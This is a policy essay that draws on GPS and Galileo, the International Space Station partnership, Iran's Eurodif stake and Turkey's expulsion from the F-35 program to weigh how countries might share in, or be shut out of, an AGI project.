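European officials did not want to rely on American goodwill, however good the signal became. In January 2002 the European Commission's transport department warned that without Galileo, Europe would lose its "autonomy in defence" over the next 20 to 30 years. Its note, published in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), also complained that one American company would not sell the decryption chip for military receivers separately. According to the note, the company sold only complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price, and the Pentagon said it could not intervene. *GPS versus Galileo* (Beidleman, 2006) found that Europe wanted better performance for civilians, independence from the United States, and a share of a growing market. Scott Beidleman, an American Air Force officer who had worked on GPS, thought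 Europeans feared that Washington might degrade or deny the signal in a crisis.

The American government tried to talk the Europeans out of building Galileo. On December 1, 2001, six days before European transport ministers were due to discuss the project, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz wrote to European defense ministers and asked them to pass on his concerns (AFP's *US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001)). The transport ministers failed to agree. Loyola de Palacio, the European commissioner in charge, said American pressure had grown since the attacks of September 11. In March 2002 the US State Department's *Media Note Explains U.S. Position on GPS-Galileo* (2002) said there was "no compelling need" for Galileo because GPS would meet everyone's needs. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned such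 projects, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*. The transport ministers released the money for Galileo later in March.

Besides protecting a monopoly, the United States had military reasons to object to Galileo. Europe planned an encrypted service for police, defense and emergency use, on frequencies that overlapped those of a new American military signal. If an enemy used the European service, the United States could not jam it without jamming its own military signal. The Pentagon had been willing to end Selective Availability because it could jam signals locally, and Galileo could have made that jamming useless. The Commission replied that it would encrypt the service and approve its users, and that its engineers could find a technical solution.

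On June 26, 2004, the two sides settled the dispute at Dromoland Castle in Ireland. The *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2008) commits them to keep their signals from interfering with each other, except locally in areas of military operations, and to use a common design for their future open civilian signals. Each side agreed to leave its open service unrestricted "except for reasons of national security". If one side wants to change its signals, the other has three months to raise a security objection, and they then consult. Neither side got a vote on how the other ran its satellites, but the United States got the signal separation it needed for jamming and stopped opposing Galileo.

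Europe launched the first Galileo test satellite in December 2005, just before the February 13, 2006 deadline to keep its claim to the frequencies. Galileo began its first public services in 2016, eight years late. The Commission estimated in 2001 that the system would cost about €4 billion, but the cost eventually passed €10 billion.

### China, Russia and India

China first sought a stake in the European system, joining Galileo in October 2003 and pledging €200 million. But Europe would not give it access to the encrypted service, and Chinese officials complained that they had little say for their money. When private financing for Galileo collapsed in 2007, the EU took over the whole project, leaving no ownership role for China. China launched the first satellite of its second-generation BeiDou system that April. It later planned a government signal that overlapped Galileo's encrypted one,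 and European officials made much the same complaint that Wolfowitz had made to them.

China was developing BeiDou before it was excluded from Galileo, so the exclusion doesn't fully explain the program. China had approved BeiDou in 1994 and launched two experimental satellites in 2000. A better offer from Europe might have slowed BeiDou, but the Chinese military would probably still have wanted a signal that no foreign government could turn off.

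Russia's GLONASS is even harder to explain as a reaction to the terms of GPS access. The Soviet Union launched its first satellites in 1982, a year before Reagan's offer, because it did not want to guide its weapons by an enemy's signal. The network was complete by 1995 but then decayed for lack of money, until fewer than ten satellites were working in 2001. Russia spent about $5 billion over the next decade rebuilding the network, even though it already had free access to an accurate American signal.

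India built a cheaper system, now called NavIC. It covers only India and about 1,500 kilometers around it, so seven satellites were enough. Several of their atomic clocks later failed, which weakened the service.

| System | Main dates | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPS (United States) | Complete in 1995; full civilian accuracy from 2000 | $500 million a year in 2000 |
| GLONASS (Russia) | First launch 1982; complete in 1995 and again in 2011 | $5 billion for the rebuilding |
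| Galileo (European Union) | First test satellite 2005; first services 2016 | More than €10 billion |
| BeiDou (China) | First launch 2000; regional service 2012; global service 2020 | $10 billion, by press estimates |
| NavIC (India) | Approved 2006; seven satellites launched 2013–16 | 14 billion rupees, or about $300 million, at approval |

### Two stories about denial

Popular accounts often trace BeiDou and NavIC to moments when the United States cut off GPS. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. More than a decade later, a retired Chinese officer told a newspaper that two of them had gone astray, probably because the Americans had disrupted the GPS signal, and that this humiliation persuaded China to build BeiDou. In the story about NavIC, the Indian army asked for GPS data during the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan and the United States refused.

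In 2002 the US State Department contradicted the stronger versions of these stories, saying that the military had plans to deny GPS to adversaries in areas of conflict but had never done so. The department had a reason to be reassuring, since it was trying to persuade Europe that Galileo was unnecessary. But the Chinese government had approved BeiDou two years before the missile launches, so the incident at most made the work more urgent.

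The Indian story may be partly true. Selective Availability was still on in 1999, so the United States could have refused India the more accurate military signal without turning off the civilian one. That would be consistent with the State Department's claim. India approved its own system in 2006, and by then the civilian signal was much more accurate.

Both governments had reason to worry even without such an incident. The U.S. Code's *Global Positioning System* section requires the Pentagon to develop ways of preventing hostile use of GPS "in a particular area", and Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that the military could already do so. Any country that could imagine fighting the United States, or an opponent it backed, could see that it might lose GPS in the war zone.

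### What free access bought

Free access made GPS a global utility. Most countries, including some rich ones, never tried to replace it. Japan, a close American ally, built satellites mainly to supplement it. Britain, another close ally, lost access to Galileo's encrypted service when it left the EU. It considered building its own system for £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020. The states that built full alternatives could afford them and either expected to oppose the United States one day or wanted to be able to act without it.

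This weakens the hope that access alone would persuade other countries to give up their own AGI projects. The United States gave away a very good service, improved it and bound itself not to degrade it, but still could not persuade its European allies to depend on it. China and Russia were even less likely to. GPS tests only part of Aschenbrenner's bargain, because Washington never offered votes or custody in return for restraint. Duplicating a frontier model would also cost far more than duplicating a set of satellites, so fewer countries might be able to refuse the bargain. But losing access to AGI could hurt a country more than losing its navigation signal, and some American allies began planning AI of their own after Washington restricted foreign access to two models in June 2026.

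The duplication did little harm in navigation. A phone that can receive signals from several systems finds its position more reliably among tall buildings, and in 2018 Congress ordered the Air Force to make new military GPS receivers able to use the Galileo and Japanese signals as well. BeiDou and GLONASS do help Chinese and Russian weapons find their targets, which harms the United States. But another navigation system does not make the others more likely to fail, whereas a second frontier AI project would bring back the pressure to race and add another chance for somebody to lose control of a system.

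## The International Space Station: admitting a former rival

Unlike GPS, which the United States opened to everyone but owned alone, the International Space Station (ISS) has partners that each own the parts they supplied and have a say in running the whole station. Since 1993 these partners have included Russia, the successor to the Soviet Union, which NASA once raced to the moon. Crews have lived on the station continuously since November 2000, including during two Russian invasions of Ukraine.

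### A project close to cancellation

In January 1984, President Reagan told NASA to build a permanently crewed space station and invited friendly countries to take part. Japan, Canada and nine European countries signed an agreement in 1988. NASA repeatedly redesigned the station, by then called Space Station Freedom, while its costs rose, and had launched none of it by 1993. Some of President Clinton's advisers wanted to cancel it, but he ordered a cheaper design instead.

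On June 23, 1993, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep the station. One of the station's main supporters told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that he had expected a margin closer to 20. The House voted again the following week, and the station's opponents lost by 24 votes.

Russia had a working space station, which the Freedom program did not. Mir had been in orbit since 1986, but the Russian government could barely pay for it, let alone for its planned successor. In March 1993 the heads of the Russian Space Agency and of Energia, the company that built Mir, wrote to NASA that merging the two programs could save "billions of dollars". The idea suited the White House, which wanted something dramatic to offer President Boris Yeltsin at his first summit with Clinton that April (Logsdon and Millar, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, 2001).

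The two governments announced a plan in September. American shuttles would first fly to Mir, then the two countries would join a Russian module to an American laboratory, and finally the other partners would add their own parts. Russia formally accepted an invitation to join in December. When opponents tried again to cancel the station in June 1994, they lost 278 to 155. The American Institute of Physics (AIP 1994) listed the agreement with Russia among the main reasons for the defeat, along with the redesign and cost-cutting.

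Sharing a project can win it supporters at home as well as opponents. Once Russia had joined the space station, a member of Congress who cared little about space could vote for it as a way to help Russian democracy, and canceling it would have meant a quarrel with Russia.

### What each side gave

Before joining the station, Russia had to give up a sale to India. A Russian company had agreed to supply two rocket engines that burn very cold liquid fuel, along with the technology to build more. The US government said the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that limit exports of missile technology, and imposed sanctions in 1992. Russia, which did not belong to the group, argued that such engines were poorly suited to missiles. Yeltsin reportedly asked for compensation for canceling the sale. The Americans replied that a place in the station and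 access to the commercial satellite launch market were enough compensation.

On July 15, 1993, after months of talks and a threat of wider sanctions, Russia agreed to follow the export rules. It would deliver the engines but keep the technology. India did not successfully fly a home-built engine of this type until 2014.

NASA agreed to pay the Russian Space Agency $400 million, mostly for the use of Mir. Other purchases brought the total to nearly $650 million over four years, according to *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a 1995 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. This was by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russian organizations at the time. The United States hoped that rocket engineers with regular pay would not go to work for Iran or Iraq.

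In December 2000, Logsdon and Millar asked ten specialists in Russian affairs and security policy whether it had worked. Most thought that space companies with American contracts had behaved better than the rest of Russia's arms industry. Russia's space agency had set up its own export control department, and the United States had sanctioned hardly any of the station's main Russian contractors. But one specialist pointed out that basic missile technology was 50 years old and widely available. Another thought China's new Shenzhou spacecraft was clearly an upgraded version of Russia's Soyuz capsule, which suggested that Russian know-how was still reaching other countries. The specialists agreed that the benefits shrank with distance from the space industry, and few saw much effect on Russian foreign policy. Nobody had measured any of this directly, and NASA had paid for the assessment, though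 it left the editors free to reach their own conclusions.

### How the earlier partners took it

The existing partners had a right to approve a new member, but the United States worked out the terms with Russia first. Although it kept its partners informed, it did not formally tell them that it wanted to invite Russia until October 16, 1993, six weeks after the two countries had signed their plan. The partners issued the invitation together on December 6.

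The Office of Technology Assessment reported "considerable strain" with the allies, who were already tired of American design changes. Europe, Japan and Canada had little power to refuse Russia's entry because they had spent years on equipment that was useless without an American station to attach it to, and Congress had nearly canceled that station in June. Allies who join a leader's AGI project early could be in the same position if the leader later admitted China.

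### Who owns the station

Fifteen countries signed the Intergovernmental Agreement on January 29, 1998. The agreement, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), counts the 11 European signatories as one partner, so there are five partners in all.

Each partner owns the modules it provides, and nobody owns the station as a whole. Each partner registers its modules as its own spacecraft and keeps legal control over them and over its citizens on board. An invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan for patent purposes. If an Italian astronaut injured an American, Italy would normally prosecute. The United States could prosecute if Italy agreed, or if Italy failed to promise within 90 days to put the case before its own prosecutors.

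A module can be credited to the country that paid for it rather than the country that built it. A Moscow company built the station's first module, Zarya, but the United States paid for it, so NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) with the Russian Space Agency lists it as American.

Partners earn the right to use the station by contributing to it. Europe and Japan each gave up almost half of their laboratory space in exchange for American electricity, cooling and other services. Canada has no laboratory, but it earned a small share of the American, European and Japanese ones by supplying the robotic arm. Russia kept all of its own segment and took no share of the rest.

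| Partner | Laboratory space | Share of power and crew time outside the Russian segment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% of its own, 46.7% of Europe's and Japan's | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% of its own | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% of its own | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese space | 2.3% |
| Russia | 100% of its own | None |

The four partners that share the non-Russian part also split its common running costs by the percentages in the last column. Any partner can sell or trade its share. The partners try to pay one another in services instead of cash, so a country can cover its part of the costs by launching cargo.

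### What the American lead role means

The agreement puts the United States in charge of "overall management and coordination". NASA sets the general safety rules, makes sure the parts fit together and chairs the main coordinating board, where all five agencies have a seat. The board is supposed to decide by consensus, but if it cannot agree in time, the American chair decides.

NASA can outvote Russia on a technical question, but it cannot order Russian controllers to fire Russian thrusters. A partner that objects to a decision can demand consultations and delay carrying out the decision in its own modules until they end. Political disputes go straight to consultations, and the chair has no casting vote on them. Each partner also judges for itself whether a proposed use of its own module is peaceful.

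Each partner in the space station has custody of part of it, and its vote carries the most weight within that part. Votes under MacAskill's draft charter for an AGI organization would cover the whole project, but half of the computers would be in the United States. The Russians' vote on the station is formally weaker than a vote under that charter, but it is better protected in practice because they have custody of their own part.

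The agreement is much looser about keeping partners in. Each country's payments depend on its legislature approving the funds, none has to hand over technical data against its own laws, and any can leave on a year's notice. Only Canada must leave its equipment behind if it withdraws, in return for compensation, because that equipment is essential to the station. The Russian modules are at least as important, but if Russia gave notice, the partners would only have to "endeavor to reach agreement" on the terms of its withdrawal.

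### What Russian help cost

NASA expected Russia's entry to lower the cost of finishing the station from $19.4 billion to $17.4 billion. But Congress's auditor, the GAO, found no net savings in its *Update on the Impact of the Expanded Russian Role* (1994). Russian participation would add $0.4 billion to the station budget and at least $1.4 billion to the rest of NASA's budget.

About half of that $1.4 billion was for two extra shuttle flights. To let Russian rockets reach the station, NASA had moved it to an orbit that passes farther north, and the shuttle could carry about 13,000 pounds less to the new orbit. The auditors priced each flight at $373 million, a full share of the cost of running the shuttle program. NASA preferred $40 million, the cost of the fuel and other supplies used by one more flight. Using NASA's figure reduces the $1.4 billion to about $0.7 billion, so Russian participation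 was still a net cost.

Delays then added to the cost. Russia's main contribution was the Service Module, which would house the first crews and keep the station at the right altitude. The Russian government did not pay its contractors on time, and the module launched in July 2000, 19 months after the date in the 1998 memorandum. According to a committee chairman at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a task force had by then called Russian nonperformance the prime threat to the program.

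NASA planned to spend about $1.2 billion to protect itself against Russia failing to deliver, according to GAO's *Russian Commitment and Cost Control Problems* (1999). The plan included a temporary American control module, a permanent American propulsion module and direct payments to Russia. Russia could not cover its costs, and in 1998 it sold NASA part of its share of the station for $60 million, giving up storage space and 4,000 hours of crew time that the agreement had reserved for it. Russia was only one cause of the overruns. By August 1999 the estimated cost of developing the station had reached $24 billion to $26 billion, and Boeing, the main contractor, expected to go $986 million over budget.

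### How the partners came to depend on each other

The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1995 that the plan put Russian hardware in the "critical path", meaning that NASA could not finish the station without it. NASA planned safeguards against this dependence, but it never launched the temporary control module, and it canceled the propulsion module in 2001 to save money. Russia never launched a power platform that would have supplied 19 kilowatts. As a result, the station has relied on Russian engines and fuel to stay in orbit, while the Russian segment has drawn much of its electricity from American solar panels.

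The arrangement soon proved useful. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, NASA grounded the other shuttles for more than two years. Soyuz capsules and Russian cargo ships kept the station supplied and staffed by crews of two.

Dependence on Russia also weakened the 1993 bargain, which was supposed to use the station to give Washington leverage over Russian arms exports. In 2000 Congress barred NASA from making extra payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Moscow was working to stop the spread of missile and weapons technology to Iran. No president did so. By 2005 NASA was about to run out of free rides on Soyuz, so Congress passed an exemption, which it later extended twice.

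### Nine years of Soyuz

After the last shuttle landed in July 2011, the United States had no way of its own to send people to the station, as GAO noted, and bought seats from Russia until SpaceX flew its first crew in May 2020. NASA bought 70 seats for flights between 2006 and 2020 for $3.9 billion, an average of $55.4 million each, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), which the Russian news agency TASS quoted at length. Prices ranged from about $21.3 million to about $86 million a seat.

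Russia used its monopoly to raise the seat price fourfold, but not so far that the station became unaffordable for NASA, its best customer. The seats cost NASA about $260 million a year on average, less than a tenth of the $3 billion to $4 billion it spent annually on running the station. The top price was well above the roughly $55 million NASA expected to pay for a SpaceX seat and slightly below the $90 million it expected to pay Boeing, according to Space.com's *Here's How Much NASA Is Paying Per Seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon*.

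The greater danger was that NASA would have no seats at all. In late 2019 the American capsules were more than two years late, and SpaceNews reported that NASA had not secured any Soyuz seats beyond the following year. With three astronauts on the non-Russian side of the station, each could do almost 12 hours of research a week. A lone astronaut would have managed five and a half hours, because maintenance would have taken up the rest of the time.

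### Two invasions

When Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, its Soyuz spacecraft was the only way to get astronauts to the station. In April NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted work on the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister under American sanctions, suggested that the United States send its astronauts up by trampoline. In May he said Russia would not take part in the station beyond 2020. Russia kept flying American astronauts anyway, and in 2015 its space agency said it would stay in the program until 2024.

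By the time Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, NASA could send astronauts up with SpaceX. Rogozin, who now ran the Russian space agency, asked who would save the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. He also stopped sales of Russian rocket engines to American companies. But in March a Soyuz brought the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei home on schedule. In July, on the same day Rogozin lost his job, the two agencies signed a deal to trade seats without payment, so that both would have someone on board if either's capsules could not fly.

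His successor soon announced that Russia would leave "after 2024", then confirmed in 2023 that it would stay until 2028. That was still the position in mid-2026, according to Wikipedia's *Politics of the International Space Station*. The other partners have committed to the station until 2030, and NASA plans to bring it down in 2031 if commercial replacements are ready. Russia hopes to start building a station of its own.

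NASA has reduced its dependence on Russia. American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit, and in 2024 NASA gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million for a vehicle to steer the station into the ocean, a job it had once planned to leave to Russian spacecraft. These steps would make it easier for either country to leave early, though neither has done so.

### China outside

Chinese officials said in 2007 that they hoped to join the station. Congress made that all but impossible in April 2011, when it passed a spending law that barred NASA from working with China bilaterally or hosting official Chinese visitors. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the committee that funds NASA, added the ban, citing espionage, human rights and the Chinese military's role in the space program. Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment every year since, with an exception for projects that the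 FBI certifies as safe. The amendment does not mention multilateral projects, but every partner would have to agree to admit China, and NASA could hardly run a station with an agency it was barred from dealing with.

China launched a small test station five months later, and has kept crews on a permanent one, Tiangong, since 2021. As with the BeiDou satellites, the plan came before the exclusion. The Chinese government had approved a program leading to a space station in 1992. The amendment did not cause Tiangong, but it removed any chance that China would settle for a share in somebody else's station. China now invites other countries to send experiments, and it agreed in 2025 to train astronauts from Pakistan.

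The space station is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to see China in an AGI project. The United States admitted Russia just after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Russia needed money and was trying to become a democracy, but it shut out China, which was getting stronger.

### Good design or low stakes

Lawyers who worked with the agreement tend to think well of it. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* (Ferrazzani and Farand, 2014) credits the partners with having the right legal arrangements. There is a case for this view. Because each country owns its modules, none had to trust the others with its property. A government short of cash could contribute services instead, and the rule about consultations gave an angry partner an option other than leaving.

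But the partners' reliance on each other's equipment, which did most to hold them together, was partly an accident. NASA spent years trying to make Russian hardware unnecessary and gave up because of the cost. It bought Soyuz seats for nine years because its replacement for the Shuttle was late. If both countries had carried out their plans in full, each would have found it easier to leave in 2014 or 2022.

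The other explanation is that neither government had much to gain by breaking the deal. The station is a civilian laboratory, so a country that seized it would get no military advantage. Russia already had the rocket technology needed for missiles, so the Americans gave little away by working with the Russians. Either side could threaten to leave, but it would then lose a program it was proud of.

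Low stakes do not fully explain why the station partnership survived, because other civilian projects with Russia ended in 2022. Europe dropped its plan to send a rover to Mars with Russia only months before launch, although the rover had no military use. Russia also called home the staff who had been launching Soyuz rockets from the European spaceport in South America. Both projects could stop without endangering anyone, but the Russians and Americans on the station shared a spacecraft that neither country could safely run alone. Three projects are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the partners' dependence on each other mattered once political relations had broken down.

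Dependence alone might not have been enough either. In 1947 Britain had uranium that the American bomb program needed, but it got very little in return. It seems that the station's partners could not easily manage without each other and also that what they stood to gain was not worth fighting over.

An AGI project might have neither the space station's mutual dependence nor its lower stakes. A complete copy of a model's weights works without the partners who helped train it, whereas half a space station is of little use. Forethought proposes splitting the weights among the members to recreate that dependence, but this would not lower the stakes. The Americans could let Russia into the station partly because Russia already had long-range rockets, while a rival admitted to an AGI project would gain technology it lacked.

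## Partners who paid for a share: Eurodif and the F-35

Each partner in the space station owned the modules it supplied. Iran and Turkey made weaker investments. In the 1970s Iran helped pay for Eurodif's uranium enrichment plant in France without ever receiving any uranium. From 2002 Turkey helped pay for the American F-35 fighter jet, but it never flew one home. The foreign shareholders that Bostrom and MacAskill imagine for an AGI project could be in a similar position, since another country would hold much or all of the hardware.

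Iran and Turkey were exceptions among the investors. Eurodif's European shareholders and the other seven F-35 partners stayed on good terms with the host government and kept their places. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a host shuts out an investor, but they show what an excluded investor has left.

### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium for power reactors. Under an agreement of December 1974, Iran took 40 percent of a holding company called Sofidif, and France's atomic energy commission took the other 60 percent. Sofidif owned a quarter of Eurodif, so Iran indirectly owned a tenth. The shah also lent the commission $1 billion to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of its output, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future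 enrichment.

Iran had also bought into a planned second plant. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* reproduces a report that Iran held 20 percent of that venture directly and Eurodif held 51 percent. Counting its stake in Eurodif, Iran's total share would have been about a quarter.

Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant* says that Sofidif's quarter of Eurodif gave Iran a blocking minority. But France owned most of Sofidif, so Iran could not have used those votes against French wishes unless Sofidif's own rules gave Iran a veto. France also ran the plant under French law and kept the enrichment technology secret from all its partners. Arms Control Today points out that this secrecy made it hard for the partners to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new equipment.

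### Twelve years of litigation

The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power, so Iran canceled the agreement and stopped paying. It then wanted its loan back with interest. France answered that Iran owed far more than $180 million for enrichment that the shah had ordered.

The loan repayments were vulnerable to a freeze because the borrower and the courts were both French. Eurodif asked a French court to freeze the repayments due to Iran, in a case decided in April 1982 (*Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*). The reactor builder Framatome tried the same thing after it won an arbitration award against Iran in July 1985, according to the summary of *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome*.

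The two governments settled at the end of 1991. France repaid a total of $1.6 billion, and French companies received compensation for their losses, partly from an export insurer. If all the money had arrived at the end, Iran would have earned about 2.8 percent a year on its loan. American prices were rising by about 6 percent a year, so the repayment bought a good deal less than the original loan could have.

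By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. It also had security grounds, because Iran was under Western sanctions and had no working power reactor that needed the fuel. According to a French text reposted by Akhbarboom, the 1991 accords left Iran with no right to uranium or technology, and Sofidif could only attend Eurodif's supervisory board and collect dividends. Iran kept its stake anyway, and Lowry reported that it was still appointing a representative to Sofidif more than 20 years later.

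Iranian officials have since used Eurodif to argue that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich its own uranium. They might have wanted their own enrichment plants anyway, but France gave them a good argument for having them.

### What each F-35 tier bought

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the American military and its allies. Eight allies joined the development phase at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid. The table uses the cash figures in GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003).

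| Level | Partner | Payment | Staff in the program office | Permitted use of technical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Britain | $2,056 million | 10 | Any version of the jet |
| II | Italy | $1,028 million | 5 | The conventional and short-takeoff versions |
| II | Netherlands | $800 million | 3 | The conventional version and the older F-16 |
| III | Turkey | $175 million | 1 | Work on the project only |
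| III | Australia, Norway, Denmark, Canada | $100 million to $144 million each | 1 each | Work on the project only |

Britain helped decide what the jet should be able to do, but Level III partners had no direct vote on it. Every partner would receive its jets before ordinary foreign customers and could earn a levy on sales to those customers. No partner was guaranteed a share of the work. Companies from partner countries had to bid for contracts, which the Pentagon hoped would keep costs down.

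The partners did get one valuable protection, because the United States could not raise their contributions without their consent. When the expected cost of development rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion, the United States paid the increase. MacAskill's draft does not give AGI investors this protection.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2018), a single agreement for the production phase, which countries began signing in 2006, dropped the partnership levels and divided costs by the number of jets each country planned to buy. Turkey now had the same formal standing as Britain. When the program's steering board changed the planned purchases in 2008, it issued *Decision Memorandum # 5* in the names of all nine defense ministries.

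### Who holds the source code

Paying for a share of the F-35 did not give partners control of its software. Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006) reported that partners, especially Britain, feared Washington would withhold the technology they needed to maintain and modify the jet. Britain threatened not to sign the production agreement, and signed in December 2006 only after receiving assurances that it could operate its jets independently.

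Three years later the Pentagon said that no partner, including Britain, would get the source code. The United States controls the main software updates. Partners can help prepare the data files that a jet uses to recognize enemy radars, but much of that work takes place at an American air base in Florida. A partner cut off from updates and spare parts could keep flying its existing jets for a while, with growing difficulty.

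### How Washington removed Turkey

Turkey planned to buy 100 F-35s. After years of unsuccessful talks about Western air defense systems, it also ordered the Russian S-400. The Pentagon warned that running both in the same area could show Russia how the F-35 appears on radar. *The F-35 Dispute and Tensions in the U.S.-Turkey Relationship* (Taylor, 2019) reports that Turkish officials thought they could manage the risk, but that Washington rebuffed their proposals to study it further. The first S-400 parts reached Turkey in July 2019, and within a week the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 program.

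The production agreement had no clause for expelling a member. Taylor explains that the United States could still stop deliveries, because it was the first owner of every finished jet and each member could block transfers under its own law. Turkey had officially received six F-35As by then, but they were still in the United States, and Turkey's seat on the steering board gave it no way to get them out.

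President Erdoğan said Turkey had paid $1.25 billion and would go to international arbitration to recover it. Ünal Çeviköz, a retired ambassador in the Turkish opposition, pointed out that Article 17.1 of the agreement ruled out courts and arbitration and left members to settle disputes by talking (Protothema, 2019). Briefly quoted a later Turkish figure of $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion for the payments. In 2021 Turkey hired a Washington law firm to defend its rights in the program (Daily Sabah, *Turkey hires US lobbying firm to ensure rights in F-35 program*, 2021).

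Seven Turkish companies had been making more than 800 F-35 components, and they kept producing them after Turkey's expulsion while the Pentagon looked for replacements. By December 2020 the Pentagon had found other suppliers for 1,005 Turkish-made parts, according to Daily Sabah. Aviation Week's *Turkey’s Ouster From F-35 Program Results In F135 Engine Cost Hike* put the cost increase for one batch of engines at 3 percent. Washington could easily afford that, whereas NASA could not run the space station without Russia.

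Removing Turkey also protected the other investors. Seven allies were buying the same jet, and each would have been worse off if Russia had learned how to detect it.

### Turkey's way back and Europe's doubts

Congress passed a law in 2019 that bars Turkey from buying F-35s or rejoining the program while it has the S-400. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June 2026 that the administration could not act alone, according to JINSA's *Still a Flight Risk* (2026), which opposes Turkey's return. On July 7, at a NATO summit in Ankara, President Trump said he would lift the sanctions imposed on Turkey in 2020 for buying the S-400 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026).

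On December 1, Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s and that "we're going to get Türkiye the F-35s". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said officials had discussed where to send the Russian systems. Two days later, Turkish officials said only that talks would continue (Hürriyet Daily News, *Defense officials*). *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026) reported that no country had publicly agreed to take the S-400s and that Saudi Arabia had denied considering it. Turkey might also be allowed to buy the jets without regaining its seat in the program or its contracts. It had already begun looking elsewhere for jets and had signed a preliminary agreement with Britain in July 2025 to buy Eurofighters (Jennings, 2025).

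Taylor warned in 2019 that harsh treatment of Turkey could make joint projects with the United States less attractive and push Europeans toward building their own weapons. Buyers were not deterred at first, and by December 2024, 19 governments had agreed to buy the F-35, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

Doubts about the F-35 grew in March 2025, when Washington briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. European politicians asked whether the United States could disable their jets remotely. The F-35 program office denied that a "kill switch" existed, but did not address buyers' dependence on American software and parts. Portugal's defense minister questioned whether his country should buy the jet, and Canada ordered a review of its purchase.

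### What the two investors had left

| | Iran in Eurodif | Turkey in the F-35 |
|---|---|---|
| Money returned | $1.6 billion on a $1 billion loan, with the last of it settled in 1991 | No refund announced by December 2026 |
| Product delivered | None | Six jets officially received, none taken home |
| Votes that counted | A tenth of the shares, held through a company France controlled | One seat of nine, with no power over American export decisions |
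| Remedies | Lawsuits, then a negotiated settlement | Talks, with no court or arbitration |

Iran recovered more than Turkey even though it had abandoned its own contract and was on much worse terms with the host. One likely reason is that Iran had made a loan. A loan has a fixed amount and a clear debtor, so a French government that wanted better relations with Tehran could settle by paying. Turkey had paid for development work that was already finished and for jets that the United States could refuse to release.

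Neither country's votes helped it once the host cited its own laws or security. The American and French governments had serious reasons, and a government with an AGI project would have stronger ones. It would probably never sign an agreement that forced it to supply a partner it considered dangerous. But an investor can still bargain over what happens after the host refuses to supply it.

### What to ask for besides shares

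Like the Tarapur fuel agreement, the F-35 agreement did not specify what conduct could make a partner lose its place. An investor in an AGI project should first ask for an exclusion clause that specifies this. The clause should also give the partner notice and time to change course, and set the refund. Turkey has at least known since 2019 what it must do to become eligible again, but Congress set that condition after Turkey had paid.

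The investor should also pay only as it receives something in return. Under MacAskill's draft, an average ally would owe about $21 billion. If it paid in seven installments of $3 billion, each due when that year's model arrived, it could lose no more than $3 billion at a time. The project would need cash before each model was ready, so the ally could deposit the next installment in a bank in a neutral country, and the project could borrow against it. Arbitrators outside the host country should settle disputes over the money, and a rule should prevent the host's companies from seizing a refund to settle their own claims.

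Refunds would be poor compensation if AGI turned out to be as valuable as its builders expect. The investor would then want the product itself: a usable copy of the weights in its own hands, computers at home to run it and the right to modify it. Urenco, Europe's other multinational enrichment company, comes closer to this than Eurodif did, because Germany, the Netherlands and Britain govern it by treaty and each has an enrichment plant on its own territory.

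A leader may refuse to give up custody, especially to a country it does not fully trust. Britain's experience suggests that a partner should raise the matter before signing, while the leader still wants its money, and get a specific answer about the code. If a government is offered only shares, it should value them as a financial investment and keep its own AI program, although MacAskill's draft would not let it keep one at the frontier.

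## What the United States offered and withheld in 2025 and 2026

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program after a long argument over one weapons purchase. But when it ordered an American company on June 12, 2026 to cut off all foreigners' access to two AI models, the company complied the same evening. In the 18 months before December 2026, the US government also promoted AI exports, approved chip sales to China and brought Japan into the Genesis Mission. It had no AGI project to share then, and most of what it offered or withheld belonged to private companies.

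### Selling AI abroad

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, companies combine chips, software tools and models into ready-to-use systems for allies and partners. The firms the government selects get faster export license reviews, priority for federal credit and government help winning foreign customers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A foreign buyer gets access to the models and custody of any machines it buys, but no say in what the American companies train next.

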